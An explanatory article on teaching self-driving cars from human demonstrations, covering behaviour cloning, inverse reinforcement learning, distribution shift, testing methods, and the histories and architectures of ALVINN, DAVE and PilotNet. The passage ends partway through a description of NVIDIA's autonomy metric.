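# Behaviour cloning and inverse reinforcement learning for self-driving cars

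## What does it mean to learn driving from human demonstrations?

In learning from demonstrations, a computer program learns to drive from recordings of people driving, so engineers do not have to write a rule for every situation on the road. Roboticists call the general method imitation learning and also use it for helicopters, surgical robots and four-legged walking machines. Its use in driving goes back to ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. It became popular again in 2016 with PilotNet, a much larger network from the chip maker NVIDIA.

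The method suits driving because most adults can drive but few could explain how they do it. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen et al., 2020) notes that people manage the task even when tired or distracted, and often remember little of the route afterwards. The main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and receives a numerical reward for good ones. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) points out that such rewards are hard to design, that a program can exploit a badly designed one, and that trial and error may be costly or unsafe. A car learning this way on real roads would risk collisions.

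### What a recorded drive contains

A demonstration is a recording of what a car's sensors picked up while someone drove and what the driver did at the same moments. In the simplest arrangement, a camera films the road while a computer logs the steering angle and speed from the car's internal data network. Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, describe a larger effort, a fleet in which each car has twelve cameras, three lidars (laser range-finders), eight radars and satellite positioning. Software can also reconstruct the path the car took from its speed, its satellite position and an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation.

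Software then splits the drive into separate moments, each pairing an observation with an action. An hour of video at ten frames a second gives 36,000 of these pairs. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Codevilla, López and colleagues use one camera image and the car's speed as the observation. They add a navigation command, such as "take the next left", because a picture of a crossroads does not show which way the driver meant to go. Their demonstrator was a program, not a person. It drove in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and had access to information about the scene that a camera does not supply.

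A recording shows that the driver braked but not why. A program can learn from it either by copying the braking or by trying to infer the driver's goal.

### Copying the driver's action

A policy is a rule that maps what the car observes to what it does next. In behaviour cloning, engineers train a policy to output the demonstrator's action for each recorded observation. The policy is usually a neural network, a large formula with many adjustable numbers, and training consists of adjusting those numbers until the formula's outputs lie close to the driver's. Written out, the aim is

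$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(\pi(o_i,c_i;\theta),\,a_i\big)$$

The recording has $N$ moments, indexed by $i$. At moment $i$, $o_i$ is the observation, $c_i$ is the navigation command (which simple lane-keeping systems leave out), and $a_i$ is the driver's action. The policy $\pi$ has adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as $\theta$, and $\pi(o_i,c_i;\theta)$ is the action it would output at that moment. The loss $\ell$ measures how far this output is from the driver's action, and the sum and the factor $1/N$ average the loss over the whole recording. "Arg min" means the value of $\theta$ that makes this average smallest, which is written $\theta^{*}$. Codevilla and colleagues omit the $1/N$ from this objective, which changes the size of the total but not which parameters are best.

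Suppose a recording has only three moments, at which the driver held the wheel at 0, 2 and 10 degrees, and the policy outputs 0, 3 and 6. With absolute error as the loss, the three losses are 0, 1 and 4, and their average is about 1.7. With squared error, they are 0, 1 and 16, and the average is about 5.7, nearly all of it from the sharp bend. The choice of loss therefore determines how much a few large mistakes count relative to many small ones. The training program goes through the recordings many times, changing $\theta$ in small steps that lower the average loss.

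This is ordinary supervised learning, the method used to train a network to label photographs from examples that people have labelled. Driving differs from labelling photographs because a policy's steering changes what the camera records next, whereas the label a network gives one photograph has no effect on the next. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) lists this dependence of later inputs on earlier decisions among the properties that set imitation learning apart. The objective above doesn't account for it, because it adds up losses only in situations the demonstrator encountered and doesn't penalise bad behaviour anywhere else.

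### Inferring the driver's costs

The other route begins with trajectories. A trajectory is the path that the car should follow over the next seconds or metres, given as a series of points. At any moment a driver could follow many of them, and a cost function gives each one a score, lower being better. (Much of the literature speaks of a reward, which is the same score with its sign reversed.) The score usually depends on features, measured properties of the trajectory. One common feature is the total squared jerk, where jerk is the rate of change of acceleration, felt by passengers as a jolt. Another is the deviation from the speed that the driver would like to keep. In the simplest form the cost is a weighted sum,

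$$C(\tau)=w_1 f_1(\tau)+w_2 f_2(\tau)+\dots$$

where $\tau$ is a trajectory, $f_1$, $f_2$ and so on are its features, and each weight $w$ expresses how much the driver minds that feature.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the cost function from demonstrations and then plans with it. Suppose a driver comes up behind a slow lorry. Staying behind it gives a speed feature of 4 and a jerk feature of 0, while overtaking gives a speed feature of 0 and a jerk feature of 3. If the driver overtakes, and drivers choose the lower-cost option, then 4 times the speed weight must exceed 3 times the jerk weight. Many pairs of weights satisfy this condition. More recorded choices narrow the range, but people are too inconsistent for any one pair to fit every choice. Maximum-entropy IRL, a widely used version, handles this by assuming that drivers are more likely, but not certain, to choose lower-cost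 trajectories. Once the weights are estimated, a planning program generates candidate trajectories on a new stretch of road and picks the one with the lowest cost.

Osa and colleagues advise choosing between behaviour cloning and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) according to which gives the more compact description of the behaviour. Lane following is close to a reflex, and a direct mapping from the appearance of the road to the steering angle describes it well. Behaviour that involves looking far ahead may be simpler to describe as the solution of a planning problem. A cloned policy remains valid as long as its mapping from observations to actions does, while an inferred cost function remains valid as long as it still describes what the driver wants. The lorry driver's preferences would probably transfer to an unfamiliar motorway better than a table of wheel angles, but only if the features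 include whatever the driver cared about. A cost function with no term for the distance to the lorry cannot represent a preference for keeping clear of it. IRL also usually needs more computation, because most methods require a model of how the car will move and many repeat the planning step during learning, while cloning can usually do without either.

### One network or a pipeline

The choice between cloning actions and inferring costs is separate from how to arrange the software. In a conventional pipeline, a perception module finds the lanes, vehicles and pedestrians in the sensor data, a prediction module estimates where the vehicles and pedestrians will go, a planning module chooses a trajectory, and a control module turns it into steering, throttle and brake. Engineers decide what each module passes to the next. An end-to-end system replaces the pipeline with one trained network that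 maps sensor input to steering or a path, with no hand-designed interfaces.

Tampuu and colleagues illustrate the difference between a pipeline and an end-to-end network with a ball that rolls onto the road. On a residential street a child may follow it, so the car should slow down. On a motorway hard braking may cause a rear-end collision, and hitting the ball may be the smaller risk. In a pipeline, the perception engineers must add "ball" to the list of things to detect, and their colleagues must then assign it different costs in different places. There are almost endless similar rare cases. An end-to-end network has no such list and can in principle use cues that nobody thought of, such as the glow of a hidden car's headlights on other objects, but only if the recordings contain enough examples. However, failures are much harder to trace in a single network than in a pipeline, where engineers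 can inspect each module's output to find the one at fault.

The term "end-to-end" has also broadened. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to many systems with recognisable stages, such as a map of occupied space, provided that training shapes those stages for the final driving task. ALVINN and PilotNet fit the narrower sense. In either sense, reinforcement learning can also train an end-to-end network, and a cloned planner can be part of a pipeline. Inferred cost functions tend to be used in pipelines, because the planner needs the positions of the lanes and other vehicles before it can score a path among them.

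### Steering now, or a path for the next seconds

A policy can output a steering angle to apply immediately, then another a fraction of a second later. It can also output a trajectory, and a separate controller then works out the steering needed to follow it. At 100 km/h, a three-second trajectory covers about 83 metres. The cloning objective is the same in both cases. For a trajectory, $a_i$ is the path the human-driven car took after moment $i$, and the loss is typically the average distance between points on that path and the corresponding points on the policy's trajectory.

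A steering angle and a trajectory carry different information. Bojarski and colleagues observe that a car's path depends not only on the steering angle but also on the car's geometry, the road surface and the sideways slope of the road. An engineer also can't tell from a single angle what the car is about to do. The kind of IRL described above almost has to work on trajectories, because a property like total jerk describes a stretch of motion and has no meaning for a single steering angle.

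### Two kinds of unseen situation

No collection of recordings covers everything, and a policy can meet a situation that its demonstrations lack for two quite different reasons.

An off-course state is a position or heading that the car reached through its own errors. Suppose the policy steers slightly too far right and leaves the car pointing one degree away from the lane's direction. At 72 km/h the car then moves sideways by about 35 centimetres every second. If the lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 1.8, a car that began in the centre reaches the line in about two and a half seconds. Human drivers correct such slips early, so the recordings contain very few cars that are close to the line and still heading for it. Tampuu and colleagues write that a model trained on an expert who always drove near the centre has no examples of how to recover.

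An unfamiliar scene contains a road, object, weather condition or event that is missing from the demonstrations. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a 2025 review, gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. A car can meet an unfamiliar scene even if it is exactly in the centre of its lane and every earlier output was faultless.

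One can tell the two apart by asking whether a careful human driver would have met the same situation on the same trip. That driver would not have gone off course, but would still have had to drive at night. Engineers can create off-course examples from existing recordings by shifting an image sideways and pairing it with steering that leads back to the centre, a technique called augmentation. For night driving, they need recordings made in the dark, a convincing imitation of them, or a way to detect that the scene is unfamiliar, so that the car can slow down or ask for help. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) proposes a planner that detects unfamiliar scenes and can query an expert driver when its uncertainty is too great.

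The field uses the same terms for both kinds of shift. Gammelli and colleagues use "covariate shift" for a policy's drift away from the expert's states, while the 2025 review uses it for the change from day to night. "Distribution shift" is also used for both. The two can occur together, as when a policy misreads a dark road, steers wrongly, and ends up half out of its lane in the dark.

### Testing against a recording and testing at the wheel

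In an open-loop test, engineers feed the policy a recorded drive that it did not train on, one frame at a time, and compare each output with what the driver did. The outputs never move the car. In a closed-loop test, the policy steers a real or simulated car, so its errors change what it observes next.

The open-loop test records the one-degree steering error once. The next frame still shows the car in the centre of the lane, because a human was driving when the camera recorded it. In the closed-loop test, the next frame shows the car pointing towards the line, the one after that shows it nearer the line, and the result depends on whether the policy steers back.

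Closed-loop tests put people at risk on public roads, and in a simulator both the images and the other drivers are approximations. *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark for end-to-end driving, classifies tests by what controls the other road users and where the car's observations come from. In an open-loop test both come from a recording, and in a typical closed-loop test both come from the simulator. *DriveE2E* combines the two approaches by giving the tested car simulated views and letting it steer freely while the other vehicles repeat the movements of real ones. The traffic is realistic until the tested car does something the original car did not, such as cutting in, because the other vehicles don't react.

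Researchers disagree somewhat about how well an open-loop score measures driving ability. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) treats a low loss on held-out recordings as necessary but not sufficient evidence of that ability. The slip shows why it is not sufficient, but "necessary" seems too strong. A recorded trajectory is one driver's choice on one occasion, and a policy that passes a parked van a little earlier or wider may drive well and still score badly. Guan and colleagues accept this when they write that a method with poor open-loop distances and strong closed-loop route completion may be the better planner.

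## How did ALVINN learn to steer by watching a driver?

Dean Pomerleau built ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University to steer the Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van that carried computers, a video camera and a laser range-finder. Every test on the van was closed-loop. The first version did not learn from a driver.

### The 1988 network and its synthetic roads

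Pomerleau's network in *ALVINN* had 1,217 inputs. A video image, shrunk to 30 by 32 points, supplied 960 of them. Pomerleau used only the blue part of the colour signal, which gave the strongest contrast between the road and its surroundings. Another 256 inputs came from an 8 by 32 range-finder image, in which nearer objects gave higher values. The last input, a feedback unit, indicated whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image.

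Every input fed all 29 hidden units. A hidden unit multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a curve that keeps it within a fixed range. The hidden units fed 45 direction outputs, which ran from a sharp left turn through straight ahead to a sharp right turn, and one more output that supplied the feedback unit for the next image. The van steered in the direction with the highest output. This small network had about 36,600 weights.

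Pomerleau thought it impractical to collect enough real images, since they would have to cover many conditions and would become useless if the camera's angle changed. Instead, a program drew 1,200 road images, varying the road's position and direction, the lighting and the noise. Because the program set the road's position and direction, it could also calculate the label for each image, which was the curve that would bring the van to the road's centre seven metres ahead. Training used backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the output error. After 40 passes through the images, the network came within two output units of the right answer on about 90% of new synthetic roads.

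On the campus, the network steered the Navlab along a 400-metre wooded path at half a metre per second in sunny autumn weather. The university's best hand-programmed system had driven the same course at one metre per second with similar accuracy, using a faster computer. Its developers had spent many months tuning it, whereas the network trained in half an hour once the road-drawing program existed.

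Later versions drove the path at up to 1.8 metres per second in sun, rain and snow, but training on synthetic roads limited them. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1991) reports that a network trained on roads that curved less than the test road performed poorly when it reached a sharp curve, because the road-drawing program had produced no curves like it. Drawing the images also took about six hours of computing, and highways with several lanes would have needed a far more elaborate program.

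### A hill of outputs

Pomerleau trained the network "on-the-fly", while a person drove the van. The driver's steering direction was the label for each camera image, which made ALVINN an example of behaviour cloning.

The network was much simpler by then, with 960 inputs, 5 hidden units, 30 outputs and just under 5,000 weights. Pomerleau explains in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990) that one sensor held enough information for each task. Even the 1988 network had driven no worse when it received a constant, obstacle-free range image. Pomerleau also removed the feedback unit because it was unnecessary for road driving and meaningless off-road.

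The simplest way to train 30 outputs is one-of-N coding, in which the output nearest the driver's steering direction should be fully on and all the others off. ALVINN's target was a bell-shaped hill centred on the driver's direction:

$$x_i=e^{-d_i^2/10}$$

Here $x_i$ is the desired value of output $i$, and $d_i$ is its distance from the correct direction, in output units. If the correct direction falls halfway between two outputs, the desired values are 0.98 for those two, 0.80 for the next output on each side, and then 0.54 and 0.29 for the two after that on each side.

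Hill-shaped targets are easier to learn than one-of-N targets because similar roads get similar targets. If the road shifts by a few pixels in the image and the correct direction moves by one unit, one-of-N coding requires one output to switch fully off and its neighbour fully on. With the hill, no output has to change by more than about 0.26. One-of-N coding also needs at least one example for every output, whereas with the hill, an example for one direction helps train the neighbouring outputs.

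Pomerleau's doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), compared these output designs on a single-lane road. Networks of each kind trained on 100 images and were tested on 66 images of a different stretch. Those with one-of-N outputs had an average steering error 34% higher than those with the hill, and took twice as long to reach their best performance. Networks with a single output, whose value ran from left to right, did worst, with an error 59% higher. The test was open-loop and used few images, but Pomerleau averaged four networks of each kind to reduce the effect of their random starting weights.

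The program chose a steering direction by finding the highest output and calculating the centre of mass of that output and its neighbours. If outputs 16, 17 and 18 have values of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7 and the rest are near zero, the centre is at about 17.1, just right of output 17. The van could therefore steer in directions between the 30 that the outputs represented.

### Two dangers and their remedies

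Pomerleau named two dangers in learning directly from a driver. First, a competent person's driving lacks examples of the car off course. Second, if the network trained continuously on the latest image, a long straight stretch would supply nearly identical images, and the repeated weight changes would erase what it had learned about curves until it always steered straight ahead.

The thesis rejects the option of having the driver swerve on purpose. Someone would have had to switch learning off during each swerve away from the centre and on again for the return, or the network would have learned to leave the road. Swerving in enough different places would also have taken a long time and been dangerous in traffic.

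ALVINN made 14 altered copies of every camera image, an early example of data augmentation. Seven showed the road as if the van were further to the left and seven as if it were further to the right, in steps of 0.25 metres up to 1.75 metres. Points near the van moved further across the image than distant ones, as they would if the van had really moved.

Each copy needed a new label, since the driver's steering was right only for the driver's own position. Pomerleau assumed that the driver was aiming for a point some distance ahead and calculated the curve that would reach the same point from the shifted position. For a copy that is shifted but not rotated, the radius of that curve is

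$$r=\frac{l^2+d^2}{2d}$$

where $l$ is the distance ahead and $d$ is how far to one side of the point the van would end up if it drove straight for that distance. Suppose the driver was going straight, aiming 20 metres ahead. For a copy shifted by 0.25 metres, $d$ is 0.25 and the label is a gentle curve with a radius of about 800 metres. For the largest shift, the radius is about 115 metres. If the driver was already turning, $d$ also includes the sideways movement of the driver's own curve. The thesis recommends aiming as far ahead as the van will travel in two to three seconds.

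The shifted copies of each camera image included ground that the camera had not recorded, and the program had to fill the gap. An early method copied the nearest recorded point, which smeared the painted lines sideways. The length of the smear depended on the shift, and therefore on the correct steering, so the network learned to steer by the smear. There was no smear when the network drove for itself. Extending the image along lines parallel to the van's heading removed this clue, and the average error on 100 real images fell from 3.5 output units to 2.2.

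To keep the network from forgetting what it had learned, Pomerleau kept a buffer of 200 training images. In each cycle, the original image and its 14 copies replaced 15 of them. Ten of the discarded images were those on which the network had the lowest error, so that easy stretches of straight road did not fill the buffer. The other five were chosen at random, because drivers sometimes steer wrongly for a moment, and the mislabelled images that result keep a high error and would otherwise have stayed in the buffer indefinitely. By 1992 Pomerleau had replaced this rule with a simpler one, which discarded the images whose removal would keep the buffer's average steering direction closest to straight ahead.

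After each replacement, the program made one backpropagation pass through the 200 images and then took a new image from the camera. About 50 of these cycles, using about 50 original images, were enough to train the network. They took about five minutes, while a person drove a little over 500 metres at roughly 4 mph. The network could then steer along parts of the road it had not been trained on, at up to 20 mph (32 km/h), the van's top speed. At that speed, the computer processed 25 images a second, or one for every 36 centimetres of travel.

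### Testing the remedies on a bicycle path

The thesis compares three training methods on a narrow paved path. All three networks trained on a 150-metre stretch that ended in a long right turn, then steered the van at 4 mph along a separate 100 metres with bends in both directions. The network trained only on the latest camera image soon drove off the right-hand side. The one trained with shifted and rotated copies of the image, but no buffer, completed the course. It averaged 29 centimetres right of centre, with a standard deviation of 63 centimetres. Adding the buffer reduced the average offset to under 3 centimetres and the standard deviation to 15.

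This comparison clearly shows the buffer's contribution. The evidence on recovery is less direct, because Pomerleau attributes the first network's failure to overlearning the final right turn, which is the forgetting problem. The comparison does not include a network with a buffer but no copies, which would have separated the two effects.

In another test, Pomerleau compared ALVINN with a human driver on a narrow path, measuring the van's position from a trail of water that dripped from a tube on its rear axle. The path had fewer fallen leaves on it this time. At 5 mph, ALVINN's average distance from the centre was 6.9 centimetres, compared with 5.7 for the human driver.

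### What the hidden units responded to

Nobody told the network which parts of the image mattered. To find out what it used, Pomerleau plotted the weights between the image and each hidden unit. When the 1988 network was trained on roads of a single width, it developed hidden units that responded to whole roads in one, two or three positions. When the width varied, the units responded to a road edge instead, because the position of one edge no longer determined the position of the other. The later networks developed detectors for painted lines on highways, and for road edges and road-shaped areas on single-lane roads.

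The same freedom let the networks pick up features that only happened to accompany correct steering. Pomerleau trained one on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side. It drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side in the opposite direction, with the ditch on its left. Its hidden units relied mainly on the ditch and detected the road itself only weakly.

A similar problem appeared on a highway. Throughout two miles of training, a patch of grass was visible at the left of the image, and its size indicated how far left the van was. The network relied on the grass, and its steering error more than doubled on images in which a guardrail covered it. Adding random noise to every pixel, a common way to improve performance on new data, made the problem worse because it hid the thin lane markings but not the large patch of grass. Pomerleau then altered or inserted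 whole patches in the training images, mostly near the upper corners, and the error on guardrail images fell to about the same level as on other images. The network could learn not to rely on the edges of the scene without passing a guardrail in training.

At forks, the network's outputs formed two peaks, one for each branch. Pomerleau reported in 1988 that the steering direction then often swung between them. The program followed whichever output was highest, so a slight change in the image could make it switch branches. No input indicated which branch the driver wanted. Later systems provide this information through navigation commands.

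### Highway speeds and a change of program

The thesis reports that a faster vehicle, Navlab II, reached speeds of up to 55 mph (89 km/h) on a public highway. The network kept to the left lane, away from exit ramps, and Pomerleau limited its sharpest turn to a radius of 100 metres so that it could not swerve suddenly into the next lane. A network trained without the altered patches drove about four miles before concrete barriers on a bridge made it swerve and the safety driver took over. The longest run with the patches was 21.2 miles (34 km), at an average of 45 mph, during which 14 other cars passed. It ended when a change in the road's width confused the network.

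These results came from a separate network for each kind of road. A network trained in sun could drive in rain, but one trained without snow could not drive in snow, because the road was darker than its surroundings instead of lighter. Pomerleau preferred to train several specialised networks and choose among them using a map or an estimate of each network's reliability, based on how well it could reconstruct the camera image.

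RALPH, the Rapidly Adapting Lateral Position Handler, rather than ALVINN, steered Carnegie Mellon's coast-to-coast drive from Pittsburgh to San Diego in July 1995, while the researchers on board worked the throttle and brake (Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute, *Navlab 5*). According to Jalopnik, Pomerleau had abandoned ALVINN and built RALPH in the first months of that year. RALPH steered for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles, according to The Robot Report. As Pomerleau (1995) describes in *RALPH*, the program samples the image, determines the road's curvature and the van's position relative to the lane centre, and combines the last two into a steering command. This design is closer to a conventional pipeline than to a single network that turns an image into a steering direction.

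## How does PilotNet turn a camera image into a steering command?

PilotNet descends from DAVE (DARPA Autonomous Vehicle), a radio-controlled truck 50 centimetres long. Yann LeCun of New York University and several colleagues, most of them at the New Jersey company Net-Scale Technologies, developed it between September 2003 and June 2004 with money from DARPA, the US military's research agency. A person steered the truck by joystick around obstacles in parks, back gardens and building sites while its two cameras recorded, and the team trained a network on 95,000 pairs of images. *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning* (LeCun, Muller and colleagues) reports that the truck could then steer around obstacles by itself at two metres a second. In test recordings, the network's choice among left, straight and right differed from the driver's in 35.8% of frames, but many of these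 disagreements were harmless, since a robot can often pass a tree on either side. But *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) puts DAVE's average distance between crashes at about 20 metres in complex surroundings. DAVE also tended to drive towards the sun when it was low.

DAVE's network was convolutional. A convolution slides a small window of weights across an image and, at each position, multiplies the values under the window by the weights and adds up the results. The output is a map of where a pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle, appears. Net-Scale Technologies' *Autonomous Off-Road Vehicle Control Using End-to-End Learning* (2004) gives the example of a 3 by 3 window on a 14 by 14 image. The window fits in 144 positions, so the image and the map have 1,296 connections between them but only nine different weights. If every point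 in the map had its own weight for every point in the image, as in ALVINN, there would be more than 28,000 weights. A network with fewer weights needs fewer training examples, so DAVE could use larger images than ALVINN did.

### What the cameras and the driver supplied

Two members of the DAVE team, Urs Muller and Beat Flepp, joined NVIDIA in February 2015 to try the same approach on public roads. Bojarski and colleagues wrote in 2020 that, for the first experiment, the team fixed three GoPro cameras to a car's bonnet with suction cups. A network learned to tell whether an image came from the left, centre or right camera, which suggested that a network could work out a car's sideways position from a single image.

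By 28 March 2016 the team had recorded about 72 hours of driving, mostly in central New Jersey, with highway driving from Illinois, Michigan, Pennsylvania and New York. The recordings included tunnels, unpaved roads, residential streets with parked cars, night driving, fog and snow. The team asked the drivers to pay full attention but otherwise drive as usual. Three cameras behind the windscreen filmed the road while a computer logged the steering.

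The network was trained to predict $1/r$, where $r$ is the radius in metres of the curve the car is following, rather than the angle of the steering wheel, because different cars need different wheel angles to follow the same curve. To follow a 100-metre curve, a car with 2.8 metres between its axles must turn its front wheels by about 1.6 degrees, and a van with 3.5 metres between its axles by about 2 degrees. For both, $1/r$ is 0.01.

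PilotNet predicts $1/r$, where $r$ is the car's turning radius in metres, because $r$ is infinite when the car drives straight. The radius can also differ by 10,000 metres between two nearly identical images, since a very slight left turn might have a radius of 5,000 metres and a very slight right turn −5,000 metres. With $1/r$, the two targets are 0.0002 and −0.0002, and the target for driving straight is zero.

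Human labellers had marked what the driver was doing in each stretch of video, and the team kept only the stretches in which the driver stayed in a lane. They sampled these at ten frames a second, because frames closer together are almost identical. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), that is one frame every two metres. Most driving is close to straight, so a network could score well by always outputting a value near zero. To counter this, the team raised the proportion of frames from curves. ALVINN's buffer of training images dealt with a similar imbalance.

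Training minimised the mean squared error between the network's output and the target. Like DAVE, the network received camera input from one moment at a time. Net-Scale had planned to give DAVE two successive frames but dropped the idea because a network can infer from them how fast the vehicle is turning. Drivers usually hold a turn for a while, so a network can predict the driver's next action very well by copying the current rate of turn. LeCun and colleagues expected a robot trained this way to drive in circles.

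### Nine layers and 252,000 weights

The network's input is an image 66 pixels high and 200 wide, with one channel for brightness and two for colour. The first layer only rescales the pixel values by a fixed rule. Five convolutional layers follow, then three fully connected layers, in which every unit has a weight for every value in the previous layer, as in ALVINN. A single output unit gives $1/r$.

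| Layer | Window | Output | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | none | 3 maps, 66 × 200 | 0 |
| Convolution 1 | 5 × 5, in steps of 2 | 24 maps, 31 × 98 | 1,824 |
| Convolution 2 | 5 × 5, in steps of 2 | 36 maps, 14 × 47 | 21,636 |
| Convolution 3 | 5 × 5, in steps of 2 | 48 maps, 5 × 22 | 43,248 |
| Convolution 4 | 3 × 3, in steps of 1 | 64 maps, 3 × 20 | 27,712 |
| Convolution 5 | 3 × 3, in steps of 1 | 64 maps, 1 × 18 | 36,928 |
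| Fully connected 1 | all 1,152 values | 100 units | 115,300 |
| Fully connected 2 | all 100 units | 50 units | 5,050 |
| Fully connected 3 | all 50 units | 10 units | 510 |
| Output | all 10 units | 1 value | 11 |
| Total | | | 252,219 |

Each row follows from the one above it. In the first convolution, a window five pixels square that moves two pixels at a time fits 98 times across the image and 31 times down it. The window covers all three channels, so it has 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 weights, plus one constant that the network adds to the sum. The layer has 24 such windows, each detecting a different pattern, for a total of 24 × 76 = 1,824 weights and constants. The fifth convolution produces 64 maps, each one row high and 18 columns wide, which hold 1,152 values in total. The first fully connected layer has 100 units, each with 1,152 weights and one constant, which makes 115,300, or 46% of the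 network's total.

The total agrees with the 250,000 that Bojarski and colleagues reported in 2016. They also reported about 27 million connections, which is the number of times the network uses its weights to process one image. The second convolution accounts for 14.2 million of these because it applies its 21,636 weights at 658 positions. The fully connected layers hold nearly half of the weights but use each only once, so they add only 121,000 connections.

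The team chose the convolutional layers by trying different arrangements. It intended these layers to extract features such as road edges, and the fully connected layers to act as the steering controller. But training adjusts all the weights together to reduce the steering error, so the trained network may not separate these roles as intended.

Steering with this network takes little computation. In *DeepPicar* (2017), Bechtel, McEllhiney and colleagues ran it on a toy car built from about $70 of parts, including a Raspberry Pi 3, a hobbyist's computer. Reading the camera, preparing the image and calculating the steering angle took 23 milliseconds on average, fast enough for 40 images a second, compared with 30 on NVIDIA's car. The toy car could steer only fully left, straight or fully right, so the program rounded each output to the nearest of the three. It still stayed on one of its training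 tracks at half throttle for more than ten minutes, until the researchers stopped it. Training the network beforehand, on another computer, took far more computation. *DeepPicar* was still the reference study for running such networks on cheap hardware in October 2026, according to *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026).

### Views from positions the driver never took

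Like ALVINN, PilotNet trained partly on shifted views of the road, each paired with a corrected steering command. Two of these views came directly from the left and right cameras, which showed the road as the centre camera would see it if the car were further to one side. The team made the others by transforming the image from the nearest camera.

To do this exactly, a program would need to know how far away everything in the image is. The team assumed instead that everything below the horizon lies on flat ground and that everything above it is infinitely far away. On flat ground, the lower a point appears in the image, the closer it is, and the further it moves when the camera moves sideways. The shift in pixels is

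$$\Delta u = v\,\frac{s}{h}$$

where $v$ is the point's distance below the horizon in pixels, $s$ is the sideways movement of the camera and $h$ is its height above the road. For a camera 1.5 metres up that moves half a metre to the left, a point 30 pixels below the horizon moves 10 pixels to the right, a point 60 pixels below moves 20, and the horizon stays where it is. The road surface then looks about right. A utility pole does not. Its foot moves 10 pixels, the parts higher up move less, and anything above the horizon does not move at all, whereas in a real photograph the whole pole would move by the same amount. The pole therefore appears to lean. Cars, trees and buildings distort in the same way. Bojarski and colleagues wrote in 2016 that this was not a big problem for training, but NVIDIA later found a network that had learned to exploit the distortions.

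For each image, the program drew the size of the shift and of the rotation at random from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation twice that of human drivers. In NVIDIA's later recordings, human drivers' distance from the centre of the lane typically had a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, which would make the shift's standard deviation 40 centimetres.

The new label is the steering that would bring the car back to the right position and direction in two seconds. Bojarski and colleagues did not publish the formula, but a standard one from robotics shows how large such corrections are. In pure pursuit, a method that Coulter (1992), in *Implementation of the Pure Pursuit Path Tracking Algorithm*, sets out, a vehicle aims at a point on its path some distance ahead and follows the arc that leads there. The curvature of the arc is

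$$\frac{1}{r}=\frac{2y}{L^2}$$

where $L$ is the distance to the point and $y$ is how far the point lies to one side of the vehicle's current direction. This is Pomerleau's formula for ALVINN's labels in a different form. Suppose that an image shows the car 0.5 metres left of centre on a straight road, pointing along the lane at 20 metres per second. In two seconds the car travels 40 metres, so $L$ is 40, $y$ is 0.5, and the label is 2 × 0.5 / 1,600 = 0.000625 per metre. That is a right-hand curve with a radius of 1,600 metres, for which a car with 2.8 metres between its axles must turn its front wheels by only a tenth of a degree.

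A car that kept to this arc would reach the centre after two seconds, but it would be pointing 1.4 degrees to the right and would carry on across the lane. But the network produces a new command for every image. As the car turns towards the centre, the point 40 metres ahead moves closer to the middle of its view, so the commands become gentler and then reverse. A car that followed this rule perfectly would be about 25 centimetres off centre after two seconds and about 3 centimetres off after four.

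Squared error gives little weight to corrections this small. If the network outputs zero for the image above, the loss is 256 times smaller than if it outputs zero on a bend with a radius of 100 metres. A network could therefore fail to make small corrections and still have a low average loss, but a car that never makes them will leave its lane.

### The Husky on the bicycle path

The NVIDIA team had no car that a computer could steer until February 2016, so it first tested its networks on a Husky, a wheeled robot that turns by driving its left and right wheels at different speeds. The team trained a network on recordings from a Ford Focus, worked out by experiment how to convert the network's steering commands into wheel speeds, and let the robot drive along a bicycle path near the office. The Husky drifted off the path after a few tens of metres.

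At that stage the training data contained shifted views but no rotated ones, so every image with an off-centre label showed a vehicle to one side but still parallel to the road. When the robot steered back towards the middle, it was at an angle to the path, and the network had few examples of what to do there. The team suspected this was the problem and added rotated images with the appropriate corrections. These were easy to make because a small rotation moves every pixel sideways by about the same amount. The Husky could then follow the path.

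This was a single path, and the team gave no measurements other than the few tens of metres. Still, it is more direct evidence that augmentation helps than Pomerleau's comparison on ALVINN, because the team reports only one change between the failure and the success. The 2016 paper does not include a road test with and without augmentation.

### Interventions in simulation and on the road

Before a network drove a car, the team tested it in a simulator built on recordings of human driving, which covered about three hours and 100 miles in Monmouth County, New Jersey. The simulator showed the network the first frame, took its steering command, and calculated where the car would be by the next frame. It then transformed the next recorded frame to show the road from that position, using the same method as the augmentation, and repeated the process. The test was closed-loop because each steering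 command affected the next image, but the other vehicles only repeated their recorded movements. Because human drivers do not always stay in the centre of the lane, the team also marked the lane centre by hand in every frame.

When the simulated car was more than one metre from the centre, the simulator counted an intervention and put the car back. The team assumed that a real driver would need six seconds to take over, return the car to the centre and restart the system, and defined autonomy as

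$$\text{autonomy}=\left(1-\frac{\text{number of interventions}\times 6\ \text{s}}{\text{elapsed time in seconds}}\right)\times 100$$

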